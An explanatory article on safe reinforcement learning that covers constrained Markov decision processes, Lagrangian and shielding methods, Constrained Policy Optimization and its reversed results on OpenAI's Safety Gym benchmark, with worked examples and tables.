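# Safety as a constraint in reinforcement learning: Constrained Policy Optimization, Safety Gym and the problem of imperfect constraints

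## What a constraint means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some of the errors can do damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that, while learning to assemble a product, could break the machinery around it or hurt people working nearby. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents without such accidents, or with acceptably few of them. It usually treats safety as a constraint in the optimization problem, so that the agent maximizes its reward while keeping a separate score for unsafe events, the cost, below a limit that a person has chosen. Safe exploration is the part of the problem that concerns harm during learning.

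### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function assigns a number to each transition. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi$, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

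The agent maximizes a long-run total of rewards. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) gives the common form, the discounted return, in which the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The starting state, the environment and the policy can all be random, so the agent maximizes the expected return $J(\pi)$, the average over all the runs that the policy might produce.

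A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$, each with a limit $d_i$. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It did not start from robots or AI: Routledge, its publisher, gives minimizing delays and maximizing throughput as typical objectives. The expected discounted cost $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ has the same form as $J(\pi)$, with cost in place of reward, and the problem is

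$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A policy that meets all the limits is called feasible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the most common mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning.

If a CMDP has few states and actions and its transition probabilities are known, linear programming can solve it exactly. The program solves for the discounted frequency of each state-action pair rather than for the policy directly. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and the requirement that the frequencies fit the environment's dynamics is also linear. The resulting policy chooses each action in a state with probability proportional to that pair's frequency. This method doesn't work for a walking robot, which has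 too many possible states to list.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. It earns a reward of 10 on the fast route but enters a hazard once, and it earns 4 on the slow route without entering any. The constraint allows at most 0.25 expected hazard entries per trip. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $4 + 6p$ and its expected number of hazard entries is $p$. The best choice within the limit is therefore $p = 0.25$, which gives an expected reward of 5.5.

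The best policy therefore picks the route by flipping a weighted coin. A robot that always took the same route would either break the limit or miss out on 1.5 points. Such randomizing is normal in CMDPs. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that when rewards and costs are measured as long-run averages, an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most $K$ states, where $K$ is the number of constraints.

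Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each entry into the hazard, cannot single out the policy the designer wanted. If the penalty is below 6, the fast route is still worth more than 4, so the robot always takes it. If the penalty is above 6, the robot never takes it. At exactly 6, every mixture of the two routes is worth 4, so the policy the designer wanted is worth no more than one that enters the hazard on every trip.

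Neural networks can make this problem worse. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimizing $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit. Any penalty below 1 leads to $x = \pi/2$, which ignores the limit, and any penalty above 1 leads to $x = 0$, which gives up far more than necessary. A penalty of exactly 1 makes those two extremes equally good and everything between them worse, including the constrained answer. The robot could choose between its routes at random, but the cosine problem requires a single $x$. Networks trained on non-convex objectives can have the same difficulty.

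Choosing a penalty also takes more work than choosing a limit. A limit has units, such as entries per trip, so someone who knows the hazard can debate it, but it takes a training run to find out what behavior a penalty produces. In one test that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, which involved training a network with half its connections removed, a search over penalties took seven full training runs. A constrained method can do it in one. They also argue that limits improve accountability, because raising a limit visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a penalty has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. They do not object to penalties where safety is one preference among several.

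Someone still has to choose the limit, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects that any limit above zero encodes an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. The robot example supports this objection to some extent. Each further entry into the hazard is worth 6 points, so the constrained optimum enters as often as the limit allows, which is on one trip in four.

### A price that adjusts

How does a learning algorithm find the constrained optimum when there is no linear program to solve? The most common answer is the Lagrangian method, which keeps the idea of a price on cost but lets the price move. With one constraint, the form that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), use comes to

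$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda \, \bigl( J_C(\pi) - d \bigr).$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the inner minimization can increase the multiplier $\lambda$, and with it the penalty, without bound, so no such policy can solve the outer maximization. If a policy stays under the limit, the minimizing multiplier is zero and only the reward remains. The best policy under this objective is therefore the best feasible one.

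In practice, training alternates between updating the policy and updating the Lagrange multiplier. The policy takes a step toward higher reward minus the multiplier times the cost. The multiplier then rises in proportion to the excess over the limit, or falls in proportion to the slack, but never goes below zero. With the multiplier starting at zero, the delivery robot always drives fast and exceeds its limit by 0.75 entries, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 6, the robot switches to the slow route, which leaves slack of 0.25, and the multiplier falls a third as fast as it rose. It then hovers around 6, with three slow rounds for each fast one. Entries average the desired 0.25, though none of the policies along the way is the right one. In their cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues also needed to damp the multiplier updates before the method settled on the constrained solution.

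*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compared fixed and adaptive penalty coefficients on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. With a fixed coefficient of 0.1, the swimming robot used 32.8% torque, well over the limit, while the two-legged "half-cheetah" used 13.9% and learned nothing useful, with a reward of −0.4. With the adaptive coefficient, the swimming robot used 24% and the half-cheetah used 26.7%, slightly over the limit but with a reward of 1,547. A walking robot did worse with the adaptive coefficient, using 25.2% torque for a reward of 592, compared with 24.6% and 3,364 when trained with no penalty. Adapting the coefficient removes the need to search for one, but it can still produce a poor policy.

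### From averages to single steps

The basic CMDP limits an average over many runs, which guarantees little about any one run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the agent can repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and can stop at any time. If damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy incurs exactly 5 in every run. If only the average damage is limited to 5, an optimal policy is to continue with probability 5/6 at each turn. About one run in six then ends with no damage, and about one in six with at least 10 units.

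Stricter constraints look at the shape of the distribution. A chance constraint requires that the total cost stay within the limit with at least a given probability. Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst share of runs, say the worst tenth. A per-step constraint must hold at every step of every run. Applied to the delivery robot with the same limit of 0.25 throughout, they give:

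| Constraint | What must not exceed 0.25 | Fast trips | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average entries over all trips | 1 in 4 | 5.50 |
| Chance constraint, 90% | Entries on at least 90% of trips | 1 in 10 | 4.60 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | Average entries over the worst tenth of trips | 1 in 40 | 4.15 |
| Per-step constraint | Cost at every step | None | 4.00 |

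The order of the first two rows does not always hold. A robot that entered the hazard twenty times on one trip in twenty, and never otherwise, would pass the chance constraint but average one entry per trip, four times the expected-cost limit. A chance constraint suits cases with a definite failure, such as a collision, but does not measure how bad the bad cases are, a limitation that Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. Conditional value at risk does measure this. For the same limit, it is at least as strict as either of the others, because the average of the worst tenth cannot be lower than the overall average or the point where the worst tenth begins.

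An expected-cost limit can also be used in place of a chance constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that expected number below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability below 1%, though it usually loses some performance. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and aerial robots, also notes that a suitable expected-cost constraint implies the probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it.

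Papers use "hard constraint" in different senses, which obscures these differences. Ramirez and colleagues call a requirement hard if the optimizer may not trade it against performance. The robot's limit of 0.25 is hard in this sense, because a policy that averages 0.3 is unacceptable however high its reward. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) reserves the word for constraints whose satisfaction is guaranteed, and by that stricter definition the same robot breaks a hard constraint every fourth trip. Lagrangian methods are therefore classified inconsistently. Ramirez and colleagues use them to illustrate how to respect hard requirements, while *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) classifies them as "soft". A CMDP can express the stricter sense if its limit is zero, since nonnegative costs can average zero only if unsafe events have probability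 zero. *SB-TRPO* and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) both set the limit to zero. However, a limit of zero gives an untrained agent no information about which actions will satisfy it.

### Enforcing a limit at every step

An agent that starts with a random policy and no other information has to encounter a hazard before it can learn to avoid it. Methods meant to guarantee safety at every step of training therefore use outside knowledge.

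Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, correct the agent's actions one at a time. Before training starts, they fit a small neural network to records of single steps, so that it predicts how an action will change a safety signal such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. The prediction is linear in the action:

$$c(\text{next state}) \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a.$$

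When the policy proposes an action whose predicted signal exceeds the limit, a "safety layer" replaces it with the nearest action predicted to stay within the limit. Because the predictive model is linear, finding that action takes a few lines of arithmetic, as long as only one limit is active at a time. In four simulated tasks with a ball or a spaceship in a walled region, agents with the safety layer never broke the constraint in ten repetitions of each task. Agents trained with penalties near the walls broke it often, even at the best setting.

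The method needs records that cover a wide range of actions, and it needs dangers that the agent can avert in one or a few steps. To allow for inertia, Dalal and colleagues kept the ball in the middle 80% of its box. Their count of zero violations also excludes the data collection, which took a thousand episodes of random actions per task and ended an episode whenever the agent hit a wall. For real plants, they suggest using existing logs and a cautious backup controller that takes over before the true limit is reached.

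Such a correction cannot save a car speeding toward a cliff, because by the last step no action is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why a safeguard must plan ahead. In its method, a designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as what must always be true or what must be true next. The designer also supplies a coarse model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment. It computes the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and builds a shield that blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

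One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Water flows in at up to 2 liters a second, and the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because up to 6 more could flow in before the valve can close. The agent can then learn to save energy, and the shield's designer doesn't need to know anything about energy use.

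The guarantee depends on the coarse model being correct. If the real inflow can reach 3 liters a second, the tank can overflow even when the shield works as designed. The agent may also keep preferring the unsafe choices that the shield overrides, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that Achiam, Held and colleagues published in 2017, requires neither step records nor a model in advance, and it constrains expected cost.

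## Constrained Policy Optimization, 2017

Achiam and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, and OpenAI, designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the cost limit, or close to it, even when the policy is a neural network. The Lagrangian approach does not guarantee this, because its early policies train before the penalty on cost has settled. Chow and colleagues prove that their Lagrangian algorithms, the closest precedent for CPO, converge to locally optimal policies. Their proof does not cover the policies before convergence, and a robot arm can hurt someone under any of them.

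### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

In each round of training, the agent acts under its current policy for a batch of steps, and the algorithm uses the data to choose the next policy. Ideally, it would choose the policy with the highest reward among those that are similar to the current one and meet the limit. But the data show only the current policy's cost, and trying out the other candidates could do harm. CPO therefore has to predict a new policy's cost from the current policy's data, and it needs a bound on the prediction error.

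The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$. This is the extra cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with less weight on later visits. This equation is exact, but the agent has only seen the states that the old policy visits. CPO therefore uses $d^{\pi}$ in place of $d^{\pi'}$. The resulting approximation, a surrogate, is easy to estimate: the algorithm weights each recorded action by how much more or less often the new policy would choose it. A second surrogate does the same for reward.

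The surrogate goes wrong when the new policy leads the agent to different states. Small changes can add up, because an agent that acts differently at one step may be somewhere else at all the later ones. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\bigl[D_{TV}(\pi' \| \pi)[s]\bigr].$$

Here $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. If the delivery robot from the previous section takes the fast route 30% of the time instead of 25%, the distance is 0.05. To find $\epsilon$, one averages the cost advantage over the new policy's actions in each state and takes the largest absolute value over all states. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up cost over time, and the other from the two policies gradually drifting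 into different states.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues proved an earlier bound for reward in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). That bound depends on the largest difference between the old and new policies in any state. The bound in *Constrained Policy Optimization* depends on the average difference over the states that the old policy visits, which an algorithm can estimate from its data. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already derived a bound of this kind for reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* adds a matching upper bound on cost, which is important for safety.

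### A cap on each change

One way to use the bound is to require that the predicted cost plus the worst-case error stay within the limit. Achiam and colleagues show that if the update also deducts the worst-case error from the predicted reward, it never lowers the expected reward or breaks the limit, provided that the first policy is feasible. But its steps would be tiny. Schulman's group had met the same problem when optimizing reward alone. Their algorithm, TRPO, replaces the deduction with a cap on how far the policy may move in one update. The policies within the cap form the trust region.

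TRPO measures the change in policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. For the delivery robot, going from 25% to 30% fast trips gives a divergence of about 0.006, and going to 35% gives about 0.025. A cap of 0.01 would allow only the smaller change. The cap also limits the error of the surrogate, because the total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence.

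CPO adds the cost constraint to TRPO's update. Let $\bar{A}_C(\pi)$ be the cost advantage of a candidate policy's actions over the current policy $\pi_k$, averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits, and let $\bar{A}(\pi)$ be the same average for reward. With one constraint, the next policy $\pi_{k+1}$ is the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\; \bar{A}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\bar{A}_C(\pi)}{1-\gamma} \le d - J_C(\pi_k), \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \| \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

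where $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence and $\delta$ is the cap. The first condition keeps the predicted rise in cost within the room left under the limit. This update has no margin for error, so the new policy can exceed the limit. Proposition 2 of the paper bounds the excess:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

As before, $d$ is the cost limit and $\gamma$ the discount factor, but $\epsilon$ is now calculated with $\pi_{k+1}$ as the new policy. The bound starts from $d$ rather than the previous policy's cost, so overshoots do not add up across updates as long as the problem has a solution.

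But for realistic settings the bound is very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted overshoot is about 140. If each step costs either 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the value in the paper's experiments, and the same $\epsilon$, the permitted overshoot is about 560 and the largest possible discounted total is 200. Reducing the overshoot in the first example to 1 at the same $\epsilon$ would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0000005, some twenty thousand times smaller.

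The value of $\epsilon$ also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, so very small steps are safer than this calculation suggests. But $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent has never visited, so sampled data is not enough to determine it.

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the corresponding bound for reward becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even when returns are rescaled to stay finite. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, point out that TRPO and related algorithms perform best with $\gamma$ close to 1, where the theory does not support them. Their bound replaces one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a coefficient that stays finite and depends on how the new policy moves the agent between states. This coefficient removes the blow-up but is hard to know before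 the agent has tried the policy.

Proposition 2 does show that the violation vanishes as the steps shrink, which is a reason to expect small updates to be fairly safe. In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which is a fair description. Elsewhere they write that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, but only the update with the full margin for error has that property, and CPO does not use that update. Like the constraint, the guarantee applies to an average over runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's approach to a limit on tail risk.

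### Computing the step

Solving the update exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights. CPO approximates it near the current weights $\theta_k$, treating reward and cost as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic. For a change $\Delta$ in the weights, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta.$$

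The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost. The number $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, and it is negative when the policy is below the limit. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the policy's behavior changes with its weights.

The dual of this problem has only two unknowns: a price $\nu$ on cost and a multiplier $\lambda$ that scales the step to fit the trust region. With a single constraint, a formula gives both, and each further constraint adds one more unknown. The step is then

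$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\, H^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

Inverting $H$ would take too much computation, so CPO, like TRPO, approximates the products it needs with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative procedure.

The price $\nu$ has the same role as the multiplier in a Lagrangian method, but CPO works it out afresh at every update. Suppose that a policy has just two weights and the trust region allows steps of length up to 1. Raising the first weight by 1 adds 4 to the reward and 1 to the cost. Raising the second by 1 adds 3 to the reward and nothing to the cost. The best step depends on how close the current policy is to the limit:

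| Current cost | Change in the two weights | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Price on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 below the limit | +0.8, +0.6 | +5.0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 below | +0.6, +0.8 | +4.8 | +0.6 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 above | −0.6, +0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 6.25 |
| 1.2 above | −1.0, 0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | Recovery step |

If the cost went from 0.6 below the limit to 0.6 above it, CPO would immediately raise its multiplier on the constraint from 1.75 to 6.25. A Lagrangian method with the learning rate used in the paper's experiments, 0.01, would raise its multiplier by only 0.006 per update while the cost stayed 0.6 above the limit.

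In the last row, no step within the trust region can bring the predicted cost back to the limit. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most. Proposition 2 does not apply to such steps. Later algorithms have kept this fallback. *CSPO* (2026) describes a 2025 successor, C-TRPO, that builds the constraint into the shape of the trust region but still ignores reward and reduces cost when the current policy is unsafe.

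Because the linear approximation can be inaccurate, CPO finishes each update with a backtracking line search. It tries the full step first and shortens it until the estimated surrogate cost and the KL divergence satisfy their constraints. This check uses the same batch of data as the update, so it can catch errors in the linear approximation but not errors in the surrogate or the sampled estimates. The new policy's true cost becomes apparent only when the agent follows that policy.

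### A margin from predicted danger

To compensate for these approximations, Achiam and colleagues also tighten the constraint, a technique they call cost shaping. In their tasks the agent usually incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state. To this cost they add the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 steps for the simplest agent, or 20 for the others. A small neural network estimates this probability and learns from the new data at every update.

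The shaped cost also changes more smoothly. The original cost is zero even one step from the boundary, so the data contain little warning until the agent has crossed it. The added term rises as the agent approaches. Because this term is never negative, a policy that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the original cost within it, however bad the predictions are. Bad predictions can still reduce reward by making the agent avoid harmless states.

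### The experiments

The paper tests CPO in simulation on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a circle 20 or 30 units across, but has to stay inside a strip through the middle that is between 5 and 6 units wide. The strip has no walls, so only the cost discourages the agent from leaving it. In Gather, the agent earns 10 points for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up.

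The agents are a point that slides around a plane, a four-legged "ant" with 8 controls and a simple humanoid with 10. Achiam and colleagues trained all three on Circle, but only the point and the ant on Gather. In Circle, the cost limit was 5 for the point and 10 for the ant and the humanoid. In Gather, it was 0.1 for the point, which allows about one bomb every ten episodes, and 0.2 for the ant. The experiments used 5 random seeds for the point and 10 for the other agents.

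"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with primal-dual optimization (PDO), a Lagrangian method given the same trust region and shaped costs. It also tested TRPO with no constraint, which broke the limits, confirming that reward and cost conflict in these tasks.

CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at the limit in the two with the point. PDO usually ended up within the limit too, but it often over- or undercorrected during training. This was clearest with the ant in Circle, where PDO roughly met the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point within its limits from the beginning, but could reduce the reward substantially.

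These results show control of an average, but a single bad update can still matter. Each batch contained 50,000 or 100,000 steps, so an ant would follow an unsafe policy for about 200 episodes before the next correction.

In four of the five experiments, the cost curves show the shaped cost, because that is what the algorithms were constraining. A curve at the limit therefore usually means that the original cost was below the limit. Achiam and colleagues did not use shaping in Point-Gather, where episodes last only 15 steps, so it is the only task in which the comparison of CPO and PDO uses the original cost.

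A separate test measured the original cost for CPO alone, with and without shaping. In both ant tasks, CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and shaping removed nearly all of the remaining excess. So shaping helped, but the constrained update was mostly responsible for keeping the cost near the limit.

Another test replaced the constraint with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of shaped cost. With a penalty of 1, the ant in Circle pursued reward and incurred a very high cost. With a penalty of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn reward. The delivery robot example has the same jump between extremes. CPO found a workable trade-off without a search over penalties.

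CPO did need some tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to change a setting in the estimate of the cost advantage, because the usual choice exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. They tried three values of this setting. For PDO they tried two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.01, although they describe the learning rate as important because too low a rate fails to enforce the limit and too high a rate makes the agent overcautious. The experiments are therefore good evidence that CPO can control cost without a learning rate for the multiplier, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned Lagrangian method.

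*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used Lagrangian method, but also more complex to implement. When Achiam reprinted the 2017 results in his thesis, he added that "the story is complicated and merits further analysis", because results on a larger benchmark he had helped build had by then reversed the comparison.

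## Safety Gym, 2019: the case for constraints and a reversed result

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the larger benchmark, in November 2019 alongside the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, without backing any particular algorithm. They thought designers should specify safety requirements separately from the task, and that constraints were the natural way to do so. They expected safe exploration to become a bigger problem because interactions with people and other complex systems would be hard to simulate, so developers would have to train agents in the real world.

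### The argument for constraints

Part of the argument comes from systems engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. That requirement already has the form of a constraint. It also has a threshold, which a cost limit can specify. Once a robot keeps a sufficient distance from people, more distance makes it no safer in any useful sense. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also scores different aims separately, but it has no standard equivalent of the cost limit.

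Another part of the case for constraints is that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce an acceptable level of harm, a point Ramirez and colleagues also make. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, a fixed fine can leave reckless driving profitable.

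A fixed penalty also doesn't limit the harm an agent does while learning, even if the final policy is safe. A constraint doesn't automatically limit this harm either. As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a CMDP defines which policies are feasible but not how an agent can stay feasible while it explores. On this point, their argument supports using constraints to state the goal, but algorithms are still needed to reach it.

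The engineering argument arguably supports a stricter limit than the one Ray and colleagues tested. An agent that must keep away from hazards seems to need a limit that applies to every run or every step. Ray and colleagues count such limits as constrained reinforcement learning, but they tested only a limit on average cost.

Ray and colleagues reject two other kinds of definition. One defines safety through the return alone, for instance by requiring that it never fall during training, stay above a minimum or vary little. This confuses doing the task well with doing it safely. The delivery robot that takes the fast route on every trip earns a steady 10 and would pass all three tests, although it enters the hazard every time. Under the other kind, an agent is safe if it can always return to where it was, so that every mistake is reversible. They accept this as a rule of thumb for some robots,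 but it also rules out good irreversible actions, such as welding two parts together.

They also reply to alignment researchers who doubt that people can specify costs correctly, an objection that the next section takes up.

### Three robots and a budget of 25

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot does a task in a cluttered arena. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in two levels of clutter, which makes 18 constrained environments. Nine more environments have no unsafe objects and are for debugging.

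The clutter includes danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a path. The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Brushing a vase therefore has the same cost as running into a gremlin, and doing both in the same step still has a cost of 1.

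Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate includes harm from earlier in training that the final policy's average cost leaves out. Suppose an agent averages a cost of 100 per 1,000-step episode in the first half of training and 20 in the second. Its final cost is within a limit of 25, but its cost rate is 0.06, well above the 0.025 that corresponds to that limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate does not distinguish an agent whose cost per episode alternates between 0 and 50 from one whose cost stays at 25.

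Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. Among agents that meet the limit, one beats another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

The benchmark does not set a limit, because its designers think whoever builds the system should choose one. For their experiments they allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5%, and many later papers have kept that number. A robot could cross a danger zone for 25 steps in every episode, or stay out of danger zones for nine episodes and spend 250 steps in them in the tenth. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met the limit on average from start to finish could contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so its runs could contain 2.5 million. The limit is useful for comparing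 algorithms in simulation, but meeting it would not make a robot fit to work near people.

### Constrained Policy Optimization falls behind

Ray and colleagues tested CPO against Lagrangian versions of TRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. They also ran TRPO and PPO without constraints. The table gives averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Violation" is the cost above the limit, so a policy that meets the limit scores 0.

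| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO's return was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but CPO removed only about 40% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed about 97% or more. Under the paper's ranking rule, CPO's higher return does not count in its favor because its policies exceeded the cost limit.

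This result contradicted the 2017 experiments, in which CPO had stayed close to its limit while a Lagrangian method over- and undercorrected. OpenAI described Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO". Achiam, the lead author of the 2017 paper, also co-authored this one. Ray and colleagues suspected that approximation errors in CPO's updates mattered more here because the environments were harder than in 2017.

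No constrained method did well with Doggo. Without constraints, it learned to walk and earned high returns. With them, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054, and both had violations of only about 0.02. They nearly met the limit by making almost no progress on the task. CPO had a return of 0.552, but its violation of 1.065 was slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO. Since the Lagrangian methods made real progress with Point, the difficulty seems to be learning to walk and learning to be safe at the same time.

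### How much the comparison proves

CPO ran without the cost shaping used in 2017, which put it at a disadvantage compared with the earlier version. But CPO had come close to its limit in the 2017 ant tasks even without shaping, so the omission probably does not explain the whole excess over the limit in Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues also describe no shaping for the Lagrangian agents.

The Safety Gym experiments used three random seeds per environment. In *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with similar tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended about 40% of the mean in each direction with three seeds, compared with 22% with five. A ranking on any one Safety Gym environment could therefore be due to chance. The gap in violations is harder to attribute to chance, because it is based on 54 runs per algorithm and appears for all three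 robots and at both levels of clutter.

Ray and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results did not show the best each algorithm could do. Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting, PPO's clip parameter, from 0.3 to 0.1. This parameter restrains how far each update moves the policy. On a box-pushing task, the change raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two related methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a competitor that had been ahead of them.

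The results also depended on the code. The physics interface behind Safety Gym received no updates after 2021, and a group at Peking University built a successor. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the group's own implementations of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with the code OpenAI had released from the 2019 experiments. The next table shows average cost as a multiple of the limit on four navigation tasks, so values above 1 exceed the limit. The 2026 columns come from *CSPO*, which used a third code library and five seeds.

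| Task | CPO, OpenAI code | CPO, 2023 code | CPO, 2026 | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI code | PPO-Lagrangian, 2023 code | PPO-Lagrangian, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 3.65 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| Car, goals | 2.49 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| Point, buttons | 3.01 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Point, goals | 1.99 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.88 |

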